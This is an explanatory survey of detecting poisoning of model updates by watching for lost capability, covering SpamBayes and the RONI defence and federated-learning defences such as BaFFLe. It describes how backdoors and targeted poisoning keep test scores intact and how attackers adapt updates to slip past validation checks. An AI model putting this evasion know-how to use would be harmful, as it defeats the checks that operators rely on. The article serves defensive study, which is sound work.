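# Loss of capability as a sign of tampering with a model's training updates

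## Model updates, poisoning and the idea of watching for lost ability

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers used to treat the weights as finished at release, but some systems now keep updating them with data from users, the web or the problems the model is given in use. Anyone who can influence this data can influence the model. Poisoning is the deliberate insertion of chosen data or changes into the training process to make the resulting model misbehave.

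One proposed way to detect tampering uses tests that many operators already run. The operator keeps an earlier version of the model, the reference checkpoint, and gives both versions the same questions after every update, treating an unexpected fall in the score as a possible sign of tampering. The method's main appeal is that it requires no knowledge of the attack and no access to the poisoned data. It works only if tampering lowers the score and honest training rarely causes a similar fall.

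### How updates keep arriving

An update is any change to a model's weights after a known starting point. Editing the prompt or the documents the model consults does not count, because the weights stay the same. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data. It includes both training that changes every weight and methods that need less computation, such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on.

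Some developers fine-tune their models on a schedule. Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The system collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights to increase those rewards. The team then runs its test suites on the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. Cursor therefore already uses a form of the check commercially, to catch accidental regressions. The proposal is to use the same test scores to detect tampering.

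In continual learning, each update starts from weights that earlier updates have already changed. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes the simplest version of this. The original model has weights θ₀, facts arrive one at a time, and training on fact i produces a change Δᵢ that turns θᵢ₋₁ into θᵢ. After each of 20 such steps, the experimenters question the updated model without showing it the fact again, so a correct answer has to come from the weights.

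Test-time training goes further and updates a model's weights on the inputs it receives during use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the usual "train then deploy" approach and updates only a subset of the weights. Nobody supplies correct answers during use, so the training signal must come from the inputs. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) lists several sources, including a majority vote over the model's own answers, training examples the model writes itself, and the input's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers in this line of work and describes it as growing fast.

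Outsiders can tamper with a model through its updates. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes people who leave corrupted data on the web for collectors to find from people who can send it straight to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. It cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users manipulated in 2016, to show how exposed such a system is. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a more automated case, in which an attacker compromises the fine-tuning pipeline and the resulting weights go live without any human looking at what changed.

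### What poisoners want

Whether an attack changes a model's test score depends largely on the attacker's aim. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers, mostly on image classifiers, and illustrates these aims with a classifier of street signs. An attacker who wants general damage tries to make the classifier mistake stop signs for speed limits for all users. An attacker with a chosen target wants only one particular stop sign misread. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this example, the classifier reads signs correctly unless a stop sign carries the attacker's mark, in which case it reports a speed limit.

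Only general damage has to lower a general test score. Cinà and colleagues write every one of these attacks as a single optimisation problem, in which the attacker tries to maximise

a × (error on clean data) − b × (error on the attacker's chosen inputs).

For ordinary general damage, a is 1 and b is 0, so the attacker pushes the clean error up. For chosen targets and backdoors, a is −1, so the attacker tries to keep the clean error low, and thus the test score good, while working on the chosen inputs. These attacks may also have little effect on the score. On a test of 1,000 questions, one altered answer moves the score by a tenth of a percentage point if the target is among the questions, and the score doesn't change if it isn't. A backdoor need not alter any answer if its trigger appears in none of the questions.

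Official guidance follows this division. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls general damage "usually detectable by monitoring the standard performance metrics", though it adds that catching the problem so late may be less desirable than preventing it. It calls attacks on chosen targets "notoriously challenging to defend against". Cinà and colleagues mention an exception among general-damage attacks, which slows a model but leaves its accuracy unchanged. They also found that general-damage attacks on deep networks assumed the attacker controlled most of the training data, and in 2022 they considered it unclear whether such attacks could do much in practice. Watching for lost ability may therefore work best against the kind of attack that is least likely to threaten large networks.

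The division carries over to language models. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) measure an attack's success rate, meaning how reliably it produces the behaviour the attacker wants, separately from clean performance, which should stay close to the original model's to avoid suspicion. Li and colleagues add a kind of harm that does not arise with street signs. Further training can shift a model's safety behaviour on ordinary inputs, without a trigger, so that it refuses too few harmful requests or too many innocent ones. A mathematics test does not measure refusals, and whether its score changes depends on what else the training disturbed.

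Watching for lost ability might still catch a careful attacker because of side effects. Training on poisoned data, like any training, may disrupt abilities the attacker never meant to change. The attacker's goal doesn't require this disruption, so experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

### The accept-or-reject rule

The check itself fits on one line. Let S be the score on a held-out test, a set of questions that stays out of training and serves only to measure the model. Hold back the update if

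S(reference checkpoint) − S(updated model) > t,

where t is a threshold fixed in advance. If the reference scored 81 and the update scores 77.5, the capability drop is 3.5 points, and with t at 2 the update does not go live. Operators who want early warning can use a canary set, a small, fixed and usually secret held-out test that they run after every update. The rule is older than language models: a spam filter of 2008 refused to train on e-mails that lowered its accuracy.

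The reference has to be a version somebody has reason to trust. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model has a benchmark report, a security review and integration tests that all apply to one exact set of weights, and that they no longer apply once the weights are updated. This makes the released version a natural choice of reference, but Ma and Wu (2026) show in *When Validation Stops Learning* that keeping it permanently can miss the loss of a skill learned later. If a skill starts at a success rate of 0.30, rises to 0.90 through honest learning and then collapses to 0.26, the loss measured against the original is only 0.04, and a threshold of 0.05 lets it through. They propose moving the reference forward after an accepted update, but only when the evidence shows that the new version is at least as good on that skill.

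Ma and Wu also allow a third verdict besides accept and reject: defer, for when the test is too small to decide. They insist on measuring how much a gate holds back learning, because a gate that accepts nothing keeps out every bad update but also prevents any learning. In their simulation of a simple pushing task, a careful gate with a limited testing budget let no harmful update through. It also missed 60% of the rounds in which a good update was available, and the final policy succeeded 60% of the time. A learner that had no gate and kept rehearsing old examples reached 100%. The task was deliberately easy and contained no attacker, so the result is little evidence about security, but it does show how much performance a cautious gate can sacrifice.

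### What an alarm is worth

An operator needs updates of known origin to judge a threshold. The counts below are invented and cover 100 corrupted and 100 honest updates, sorted by how far the score fell.

| Fall in score | Corrupted updates | Honest updates | Corrupted ÷ honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a gain | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Up to 2 points | 20 | 30 | 0.7 |
| More than 2, up to 5 points | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |
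| More than 5 points | 30 | 5 | 6.0 |

The detection rate is the share of corrupted updates that the rule flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest updates that it flags by mistake. With t at 5 points these are 30% and 5%. Lowering t to 2 raises them to 50% and 20%. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a detector scores a random corrupted update above a random honest one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Comparing every corrupted update in the table with every honest one gives an AUROC of 0.67.

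An AUROC depends heavily on which clean cases go into it. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, trained small language models on a stream of true and false claims and tried to detect the lies by how strongly each claim contradicted what the original model had learned. This separated lies about known facts from true statements about unfamiliar things with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.83. When the clean cases were legitimate corrections of known facts, the AUROC was only 0.53, barely better than chance. A detector of capability drops has the same problem if its designers test it only on mild honest updates. Its false positive rate is no more reliable, since, as *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) puts it, "a false-alarm guarantee certified only on calibration data is not a guarantee".

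Where to put the threshold depends on the stakes as well. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives a condition, worked out for changes to an agent's stored skills, that applies equally to weights. If a share p of proposals is good and brings an average gain G, while the rest bring an average loss L, a gate leaves the system better off when

p × (share of good proposals accepted) × G > (1 − p) × (share of harmful ones accepted) × L.

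The same reasoning applies to the table if honest updates count as good and corrupted ones as harmful. Lowering t from 5 points to 2 stops another 20% of the corrupted updates but also rejects another 15% of the honest ones. If one update in a hundred is corrupt, the change is worthwhile only if a corrupted update does at least about 74 times as much harm as an honest one does good. That may well be true of a backdoor in a banking assistant, but not of corruption that makes a model slightly worse at trivia.

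The last column of the table is the one that matters for reading an alarm. It is the likelihood ratio:

P(a drop of this size, given tampering) ÷ P(a drop of this size, given honest training).

Multiplying the odds of tampering before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 6 makes the odds six times as high, but tampering can still be improbable where it is rare. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however large the drop is. Sampling noise alone produces small drops in both columns.

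Honest training can cause large losses of ability. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) names the loss of general abilities as the main risk of continuing to train a language model on new text, and *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes losses of general knowledge and reasoning after fine-tuning on narrow data. This ordinary forgetting can lower a test score exactly as deliberate damage would. Mixing other prompts into test-time reinforcement learning can also reduce accuracy on reasoning problems, a loss called the reasoning tax.

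The numerator is the detection rate for all tampered updates, which averages over attacks with different aims. Suppose a fifth of tampered updates do general damage and trip the alarm 90% of the time, while the rest are backdoors that trip it 10% of the time, the same rate as honest updates. The combined detection rate is then 26%, with 18 points coming from general damage, and the ratio is 2.6. If every attack were a backdoor, the ratio would be 1. If the attackers also took more care than honest engineers to preserve the model's general abilities, the ratio would fall below 1, and a drop in ability would be mild evidence that nobody tampered.

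Metales and Grabenheinrich applied this kind of likelihood-ratio test to their poisoned stream. After each batch of claims, they measured how far the model's preference for the truth had weakened on up to 200 old, unrelated facts. They then tested whether the drift was better explained by what they had seen in clean learning or by that drift plus a fixed extra amount. When the drift was too large, they restored the model's previous weights. The test slowed learning. When 30% of the claims were lies, the share of true new facts learned fell from 80% to 74%. The test also failed to filter out the lies. Their explanation is that "a lie barely affects facts other than the one it targets". A simpler rule undid any batch that lowered the score on the old facts by more than 0.02. When half the claims were lies, it undid 94 of 100 batches and, with them, most of the learning. These experiments used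 single facts in a model of 1.5 billion weights, and cruder or larger-scale poisoning may well be easier to detect.

Their test was calibrated to distinguish damage from ordinary drift, but damage can have causes other than tampering. Inferring tampering from damage requires experiments to measure how often corruption lowers a model's abilities and how often honest updates lower them just as far.

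## The 2008 spam filter that refused mail which lowered its accuracy

An early version of the accept-or-reject rule protected an e-mail filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (April 2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, through the mail it learned from. They then tried to defend the filter by measuring how each message affected its accuracy before accepting it for training.

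### Corrupting a filter through its own retraining

Spam changes, so a filter has to keep learning. The researchers considered an organisation that retrains SpamBayes every week or so on all the mail it receives, which lets anyone who can send it mail add to the training data. In their experiments, the attacker controls the text of some messages but not their labels. These messages enter the training set correctly labelled as spam, so the attack doesn't depend on labelling mistakes.

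SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 and 1:

score = (share of spam containing the word) ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

The filter pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value and combines the scores of the words that most strongly indicate spam or legitimate mail into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels a message legitimate if that score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

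The attack raises the scores of rare words most. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in 50 of the legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0 before the adjustment for rarity. After the filter trains on 100 attack messages containing the word, that score rises to 0.66. For a word that occurs in 1,000 legitimate messages, it would rise only to 0.09. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message, but several rare words probably will. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gives this as a reason why the attack succeeded so well.

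The researchers' broad attack, called a dictionary attack, raises the scores of a very large number of words at once. When attack messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, one version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A user would probably switch off such a filter, which would let the spammer's advertisements through. The attack was easier to notice than the 1% suggests because the messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained between six and seven times as many words as all the original mail.

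The focused attack targets one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and the attacker has to guess some of its words. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. Nelson (2010) repeated the experiment with somewhat longer target messages in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. When the attacker knew half the words, the filter labelled three quarters of the targets spam and the rest unsure.

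It is unclear how much of this happened outside the laboratory. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) noted that a very similar attack had been public since 2004 and that he had not seen spammers use it. Nelson later reproduced some suspicious messages that his colleagues had received, though too few to poison a large commercial filter.

### Testing each message before training on it

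The defence is called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Nelson credits a preliminary version to the master's thesis of Udam Saini, one of the 2008 paper's co-authors. For each candidate message, the procedure is:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing mail for training, and another 50 for testing.
2. Train one small filter on the 20 messages and a second on the same 20 plus the candidate.
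3. Run both filters on the 50 held-out messages and compare their errors.
4. Repeat with fresh draws, five in all, and average the difference.
5. Refuse to train on the candidate if the average loss exceeds a threshold.

This is the accept-or-reject rule with a single e-mail as the update. The small training sample makes the e-mail's effect much easier to measure, because one message among 21 is almost 5% of what the filter learns from, while in a training set of 10,000 it would be 0.01%.

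Nelson and colleagues tested the procedure on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the broad attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Training on any of the attack messages reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter labelled correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between these values gives 100% detection with no false positives.

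The paper calls these experiments preliminary, and the margin is thinner than the perfect score suggests. Half of the mail was spam, so each test contained only about 25 legitimate messages, and training on one ordinary spam message could stop the filter from classifying four of them correctly. Zero false alarms in 120 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, and possibly higher, because the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 came from the same data.

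Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) later ran a larger test in *The security of machine learning*, training on 100 messages at a time and testing on another 100. To set the threshold, they measured the impact of 50 honest messages, then refused any candidate whose impact fell more than three standard deviations below the median. RONI now wrongly refused 2.8% of legitimate mail and 3.1% of ordinary spam. It still caught every broad attack message, each of which was more than five standard deviations from the median.

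They also measured how the attacks affected filters trained on about 1,000 messages, with 1% contamination. The last column below is the unweighted average of the two before it.

| Training mail | Legitimate mail labelled correctly | Spam labelled correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, unscreened | 97% | 80% | 88.5% |
| Broad attack, weakest version | 66% | 98% | 82% |
| Broad attack, stronger version | 47% | 99% | 73% |
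| Broad attack, simulated ideal version | 4.6% | 100% | 52% |
| Any of these attacks, after RONI | 95% | 87% | 91% |

Whether a drop in accuracy is visible can depend on what the test contains and how the operator combines the results. The attacked filters caught more spam than the clean one, because a filter that flags almost everything as spam misses very little of it. An operator who tested only on spam would have recorded an improvement. Under the weakest attack, the average score drops by only 6.5 points, while the score on legitimate mail drops by 31. The 2010 version of RONI avoids this problem by measuring the two kinds of mail separately and refusing any message that significantly lowers accuracy on either.

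In the last row, RONI refused about 3% of honest mail. The filter trained on the rest caught 87% of spam instead of 80%, though its accuracy on legitimate mail fell by about two points. Barreno and colleagues suggest that training on some honest messages does more harm than good. RONI was designed to keep out harmful training data whatever the sender's intentions, so refusing these messages is a mistake only if a refusal is supposed to indicate an attack. However, RONI may also refuse a new type of spam that a user has labeled correctly, because it looks unlike earlier spam and more like legitimate mail. The researchers could not say how often that would happen in practice.

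### Why the focused attack hardly shows

The 2008 version of RONI failed to separate the focused attack's messages from ordinary ones. The 2010 version did slightly better. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. RONI also refused 3.1% of honest spam, so the likelihood ratios were roughly 2 and 8, compared with 32 for the broad attack. An alarm was still some evidence of an attack, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that there was no attack. When the attacker knew every word, 79% of the targeted messages were still classified as spam or unsure after RONI was applied.

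The scoring formula explains most of this. SpamBayes scores each word separately, so training on a focused message raises the scores of the words in that message and slightly lowers the others. A held-out message that shares few of the raised words gets nearly the same score as before. If the target were among the 50 test messages and the attack affected nothing else, the loss would be one message, while ordinary spam could cause a loss of 4.4. The broad attack changes the scores of words found in almost every message, so its effect shows up in almost any sample of mail. This also explains the rise from 7% to 25%, since an attacker who guesses more words correctly also raises the scores of more words that occur in other people's mail.

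A test can catch a focused attack if it includes the targeted message. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a target-aware version of RONI that measures only the effect on the target, not general accuracy. But as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out, the defender has to know what the attacker wants misclassified. A firm waiting for bids could perhaps add sample bids to its test, but for most mail nobody knows the target in advance.

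### Availability and integrity

Two years before the SpamBayes experiments, the same group proposed terms for such attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which used a network intrusion detector as its example. An attack on integrity gets something harmful past the detector, while an attack on availability causes so many errors that the system becomes effectively unusable. By these definitions, only an attack on availability has to lower a general test score.

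Both SpamBayes attacks, however, are attacks on availability in the group's own terms, because both make the filter reject legitimate mail. They differ on another dimension of the 2006 scheme, which runs from indiscriminate to targeted attacks, and this difference predicts RONI's results. Usage has since shifted, and NIST now counts targeted poisoning as a violation of integrity and reserves "availability" for indiscriminate damage. Under those definitions, the two terms do distinguish the two attacks.

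Nelson's dissertation includes an attack on integrity in the original sense. The attacker uses harmless-looking messages to train the filter to treat mail with certain features as legitimate, then sends spam with those features. When the attacker controlled about 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified more than 80% of the attacker's spam, up from about 10%. The effect on everyone else's mail was minimal, so a general accuracy test would show very little. The attack requires users to accept the misleading messages as legitimate. Huang and colleagues thought this unrealistic for a filter serving individuals or small organisations, so they concentrated on availability.

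The 2006 paper also suggests a precursor to the canary set, a special test set of known intrusions, variants of them and similar random points, to be run after training. If the detector misses a disproportionate number of the intrusions, someone may have tampered with its training. The paper presents this idea as speculation. Unlike RONI, the test checks the finished detector rather than judging each training example separately.

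### The cost of testing every example

If an operator screens n examples, repeats each trial on k random draws and uses m test items each time, RONI needs n × k extra training runs and n × k × m test results. With the 2008 settings, an inbox of 10,000 messages requires training 50,000 small filters and making 2.5 million classifications. SpamBayes learns by counting words, so each run and classification takes little computation, but the unoptimised 2010 version of RONI made training take about a hundred times as long. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) calls the method sample-inefficient, and NIST notes that later screening methods reduced the computation.

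RONI would take an impractical amount of computation for a language model. For an update built from 10,000 examples and a test of 1,000 questions, it would take 10,000 training runs and 10 million answers, even with a single draw per example. At one answer per second, the answers alone would take about 116 days. Testing the whole update at once takes one training run, which the operator was going to do anyway, and 1,000 answers, which would take about 17 minutes.

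Testing whole updates is faster than testing single examples, and there are two other reasons to do it. A small training set makes the effect of one example easier to measure, but a language model trained on 20 examples would have no reasoning ability to lose, and in a full-sized model the effect of one example is too small to distinguish from the noise of the test. Several poisoned examples may also do harm together that none of them does alone, as *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* observes of targeted attacks.

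RONI trained and tested its small filters on mail the organisation already had, which the method assumes is clean. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) objects that such data can be expensive or impossible to collect, that an attacker may corrupt it, and that a defender with plenty of it could train on it alone. The last objection is weaker for a whole-update test, because 1,000 clean questions may be enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

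If 10,000 examples are tested in bulk and 100 are corrupt, refusing the update discards the 9,900 honest ones, and the score doesn't show which examples caused the damage. Honest updates can also lower accuracy, which is why *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) found RONI ineffective when many participants train a shared model.

An attacker can also spread the damage over many updates. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a network anomaly detector that retrained every week on traffic the previous week's version had not flagged. The attacker added a little misleading traffic and increased the amount weekly. When the amount grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed far more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice. Each version learned from slightly corrupted traffic and then filtered the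 training data for the next. An operator who compares each update only with the one before it runs a similar risk, because many small losses can add up without any one of them crossing the threshold.

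## Testing updates from strangers: federated learning, 2017 to 2021

In federated learning, a server builds a shared model from updates that many devices compute on their own data. The server never sees that data, whereas the owner of a spam filter can read the e-mails it learns from. Google proposed the method in 2016, according to *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022). *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit models of the Chinese bank WeBank all use it. The participants, called clients, can be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals.

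Training runs in rounds:

1. The server sends the current global model to a selection of clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the change in the weights, its local update.
3. The server merges the local updates, usually by averaging them, and applies the result to get the next global model.

Any client may be malicious, and the server can't screen training examples it doesn't have. It can compare the local updates, and several merging rules do this. Krum selects the single local model closest to its neighbours. For each weight, the trimmed mean drops the most extreme values and averages the rest, while the median takes the middle value. These rules work best when honest updates are similar, but they often differ because people use their phones differently. The server also can't compare updates under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects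 clients' privacy by showing the server only the merged result. Testing what the model can do requires neither the training data nor similar clients, so it became one of the main defences.

### Refusing the updates that do most harm

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, adapted the spam filter's Reject On Negative Impact rule to local updates. The server keeps a small validation set and calculates for each client

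impact = error of the global model merged with this client − error of the global model merged without it.

The server then drops the c clients with the largest impact and merges the rest, where c is its upper estimate of how many clients an attacker controls. This procedure is called error-rate-based rejection, and loss-based rejection is the same except that it uses the model's loss, which also reflects how confident the model was in each answer. Both rules take far less computation than the spam filter's version because the clients have already done the training. With 100 clients and 100 validation images, the server builds 101 merged models and classifies about 10,000 images per round.

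The researchers tested the merging rules on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a simple logistic regression classifier and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attacks were designed to reduce the model's overall accuracy, and each was tailored to one merging rule. The table shows the percentage of test digits that the resulting model got wrong.

| Merging rule and defence | No attack | Attack tailored to Krum | Attack tailored to trimmed mean |
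|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14 | 72 | 13 |
| Krum + error-rate rejection | 14 | 62 | 13 |
| Krum + loss rejection | 14 | 58 | 14 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 | 15 | 23 |
| Trimmed mean + error-rate rejection | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| Trimmed mean + loss rejection | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Median | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| Median + error-rate rejection | 13 | 21 | 25 |
| Median + loss rejection | 13 | 20 | 13 |

Loss-based rejection completely undid the attack tailored to the trimmed mean. Rejection by error rate hardly helped, and with the median it made the results worse. The small validation set probably explains much of the difference. One client in 100 changes the merged model only slightly, and on 100 images the error rate can change only in steps of one percentage point, so many clients will have a measured impact of zero. The loss reflects small changes in the model's confidence even when its answers stay the same.

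Neither rule was enough to protect Krum. The model still misclassified 58% of the digits with loss-based rejection, and 48% when the server dropped every client that either rule flagged. This is probably because Krum copies one local model and ignores the others. Removing a client that Krum did not choose usually changes nothing, and if the server removes a malicious model that Krum would have chosen, a similar one may take its place.

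In several cells of the table, the defence increased the error. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the defence removing honest local models. The rules drop c clients in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. On MNIST without an attack, dropping these clients did not measurably reduce accuracy. But the researchers warn that the global model will adapt more slowly to new kinds of data, since clients with such data can look harmful.

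An attack can also ruin a model without lowering its score. Fang and colleagues considered returning to an earlier version whenever the training error rose unusually, but when they attacked every round, the error kept falling until training converged. Choosing the best global model from the whole run helped little. For a neural network whose updates were merged by Krum, even the best version got 69% of the digits wrong, compared with 10% without an attack. The attack had kept the model from becoming accurate in the first place, so there was no loss of capability to detect. Operators who update a released language model are better placed to notice such a loss, because their reference checkpoint was already capable before strangers contributed.

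### Borrowing the clients' data for the test

A server without user data may not have a good validation set. In *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019) proposed that clients test models as well as train them. The server merges small groups of local updates and sends each group's model to several other clients. For each class of input, these clients answer only yes or no to whether the model still classifies it correctly, because a malicious client could otherwise report an enormous score for a poisoned model. With three testers, one complaint halves the group's weight in the global model and two reduce it to zero. In a trial with ten groups, one of them malicious, halving the malicious group's weight reduced the attack's success rate to about 15%.

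Zhao and colleagues had reason to expect malicious updates to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. A malicious update must be large to survive being averaged with honest ones, and large updates tend to have this side effect. Because the need for a large update comes from the averaging, it may be much weaker for an attacker who corrupts a single training run.

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, had clients test the new global model instead of its parts, which made the defence compatible with secure aggregation. The procedure has five steps:

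1. The server merges the local updates and sends the new global model to ten random clients, along with the last 21 versions that it accepted.
2. Each client runs all these versions on its own labelled data. For every class, it records how often the model misses members of the class and how often it wrongly assigns other inputs to it.
3. The client calculates how these error rates changed from each version to the next. With ten classes, each update becomes a list of 20 changes.
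4. The client compares the newest list with the earlier ones using the local outlier factor, a number that rises above 1 when a point is more isolated than its nearest neighbours. If the newest update's factor is higher than the average for the last few accepted updates, the client votes to reject it.
5. If enough clients vote to reject, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

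The clients therefore look for unusual changes in errors. Even a sudden improvement in one class can count as evidence against an update.

### Errors that an average hides

Breaking errors down by class extends the spam filter's separate scores for spam and legitimate mail. Suppose a test covers ten equally common classes and the model gets 10% of each wrong. If the error in one class doubles to 20%, the overall error rises only to 11%. If the error in another class also falls to zero, the overall error stays at 10%, although two of the roughly 20 numbers that a BaFFLe client tracks have each changed by 10 percentage points.

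Error rates for individual classes are noisier than the overall rate. Each class contains only a tenth of the test data, so random variation in its error rate is about three times as large (the square root of ten). Damage confined to one class shows up ten times as strongly in that class's rate, so the ratio of signal to noise still improves about threefold. If the damage is spread evenly over all classes, the breakdown mostly adds noise. An operator also has more numbers to watch, any of which can look unusual by chance. BaFFLe deals with this by comparing the whole list of changes with earlier lists.

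Andreina and colleagues tested the method with 100 clients on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and with 3,550 clients on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, a single malicious client attacked an already accurate model three times in each of five runs. The backdoor made the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the testing clients had such pictures, so they could notice only the backdoor's side effects. The experiment therefore directly tests whether a backdoor disturbs abilities that the attacker did not mean to change.

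With 20 earlier updates for comparison and a quorum of five votes, the clients and the server together caught every attack and wrongly rejected about 3% to 4% of honest rounds. On FEMNIST they made no mistakes, but the attack there made the model misread an entire class, which is much easier to notice.

The perfect detection rate is less certain than it sounds. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from at most 45 attacks, across three ways of dividing the data between clients and server, so the true miss rate could still be about 6%. The number of earlier updates used for comparison mattered more. With only ten, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 30, the clients alone missed between 20% and 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10. The researchers chose 20 after seeing these results, which an operator facing an unknown attack would not have.

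If one round in 1,000 contains an attack, a false positive rate of 4% means about 40 false alarms for every attack. This may be acceptable when the test is used to accept or reject updates, since each false alarm wastes only one round of training.

The method assumes that the earlier versions were clean. To test this, Andreina and colleagues attacked a model early in its training, before switching the defence on. On CIFAR-10, these backdoors disappeared within about a round of further training, and BaFFLe later caught all but one of the attacks across both datasets. Each tester also has to download the history of earlier versions, which is about 200 megabytes before compression for a 10-megabyte model. For a language model with seven billion weights stored at two bytes each, it would be nearly 300 gigabytes.

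### Questions the attacker has not seen

Andreina and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how BaFFLe worked, including its settings, and adjusted each malicious update until it looked normal on the attacker's own data. The table shows the share of these attacks that BaFFLe missed on CIFAR-10.

| Share of data held by clients | Server tests alone | Clients test alone | Both test |
|---|---|---|---|
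| 90% | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are multiples of a ninth, which suggests about nine attacks per cell, so differences of one or two attacks mean little. But the server alone had caught every attack that did not try to evade the test, and when the attacker did try, a third of the updates got past the server in two of the three settings. Clients and server together still caught every attack.

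The researchers explain that the attacker could check the malicious model only on the attacker's own data. A model that still gives the right answers on one set of photographs may not do so on photographs held by ten other people. The defense works because the attacker doesn't know the validation data, so it would weaken if the attacker could collect a representative sample, which may not be very hard for common objects. Later proposals to keep a language model's reference texts secret rely on the same reasoning.

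Using many testers also reduces false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the server alone wrongly rejected between 11% and 19% of honest rounds, compared with 2% to 3% for the clients' vote. This is roughly what voting should achieve. If ten testers each misjudged 15% of honest updates independently, five or more would be wrong in only about 1% of rounds.

However, malicious clients can vote too. Let m be the number of malicious voters among ten, and r the share of honest voters who fail to recognise a poisoned model. The quorum must be larger than m, or the attacker could block every honest update, and it can't exceed (1 − r)(10 − m), or the remaining voters could not reject a poisoned one. Both conditions can hold only if

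m < 10(1 − r) ÷ (2 − r).

In the worst case that Andreina and colleagues observed, half of the testers misjudged the poisoned model, which puts the limit at 3.3 malicious voters. With three malicious voters, the quorum would have to be about four, so a single false alarm from an honest client would be enough to block a good update.

### Backdoors that leave the score alone

BaFFLe depended on side effects that other backdoors produced only weakly. Nine of the 20 clients in the *CrowdGuard* (2022) experiments were malicious, and the clients' data varied widely. The backdoor worked on 80% of the inputs meant to trigger it, while accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell only from 62.0% to 61.5%, a difference of 50 correct answers on the standard 10,000-image test.

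An earlier defence that assumes attacks lower accuracy did worse than no defence. The backdoor's success rate rose to 100%, with ordinary accuracy at 61.2%. The backdoor also succeeded every time under Krum, and the model's ordinary accuracy was 63.8%, higher than the clean model's. *CrowdGuard* gives a plausible reason for such gains. Honest clients trained on narrow data can lower the merged model's accuracy, so removing some of them can raise it.

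BaFFLe checks more than overall accuracy, but it failed in a separate comparison in the same study, where the backdoor still worked on 80% of its inputs. The model in that comparison was less mature than the one in BaFFLe's main experiment, and the researchers were promoting a rival method. Still, the result shows that a backdoor need not cause the side effects Andreina and colleagues detected.

### When honest clients look malicious

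An honest update from someone who photographs only cats and dogs will make the model better at recognizing cats and dogs and possibly worse at everything else. Zhao and colleagues simulated clients almost this narrow by giving each one two blocks of training data, each containing a single class. Merging such updates balances them out, but testing one update alone may show a serious loss of ability. This loss is ordinary forgetting on a small scale, and a threshold strict enough to stop attackers may also exclude people with unusual data.

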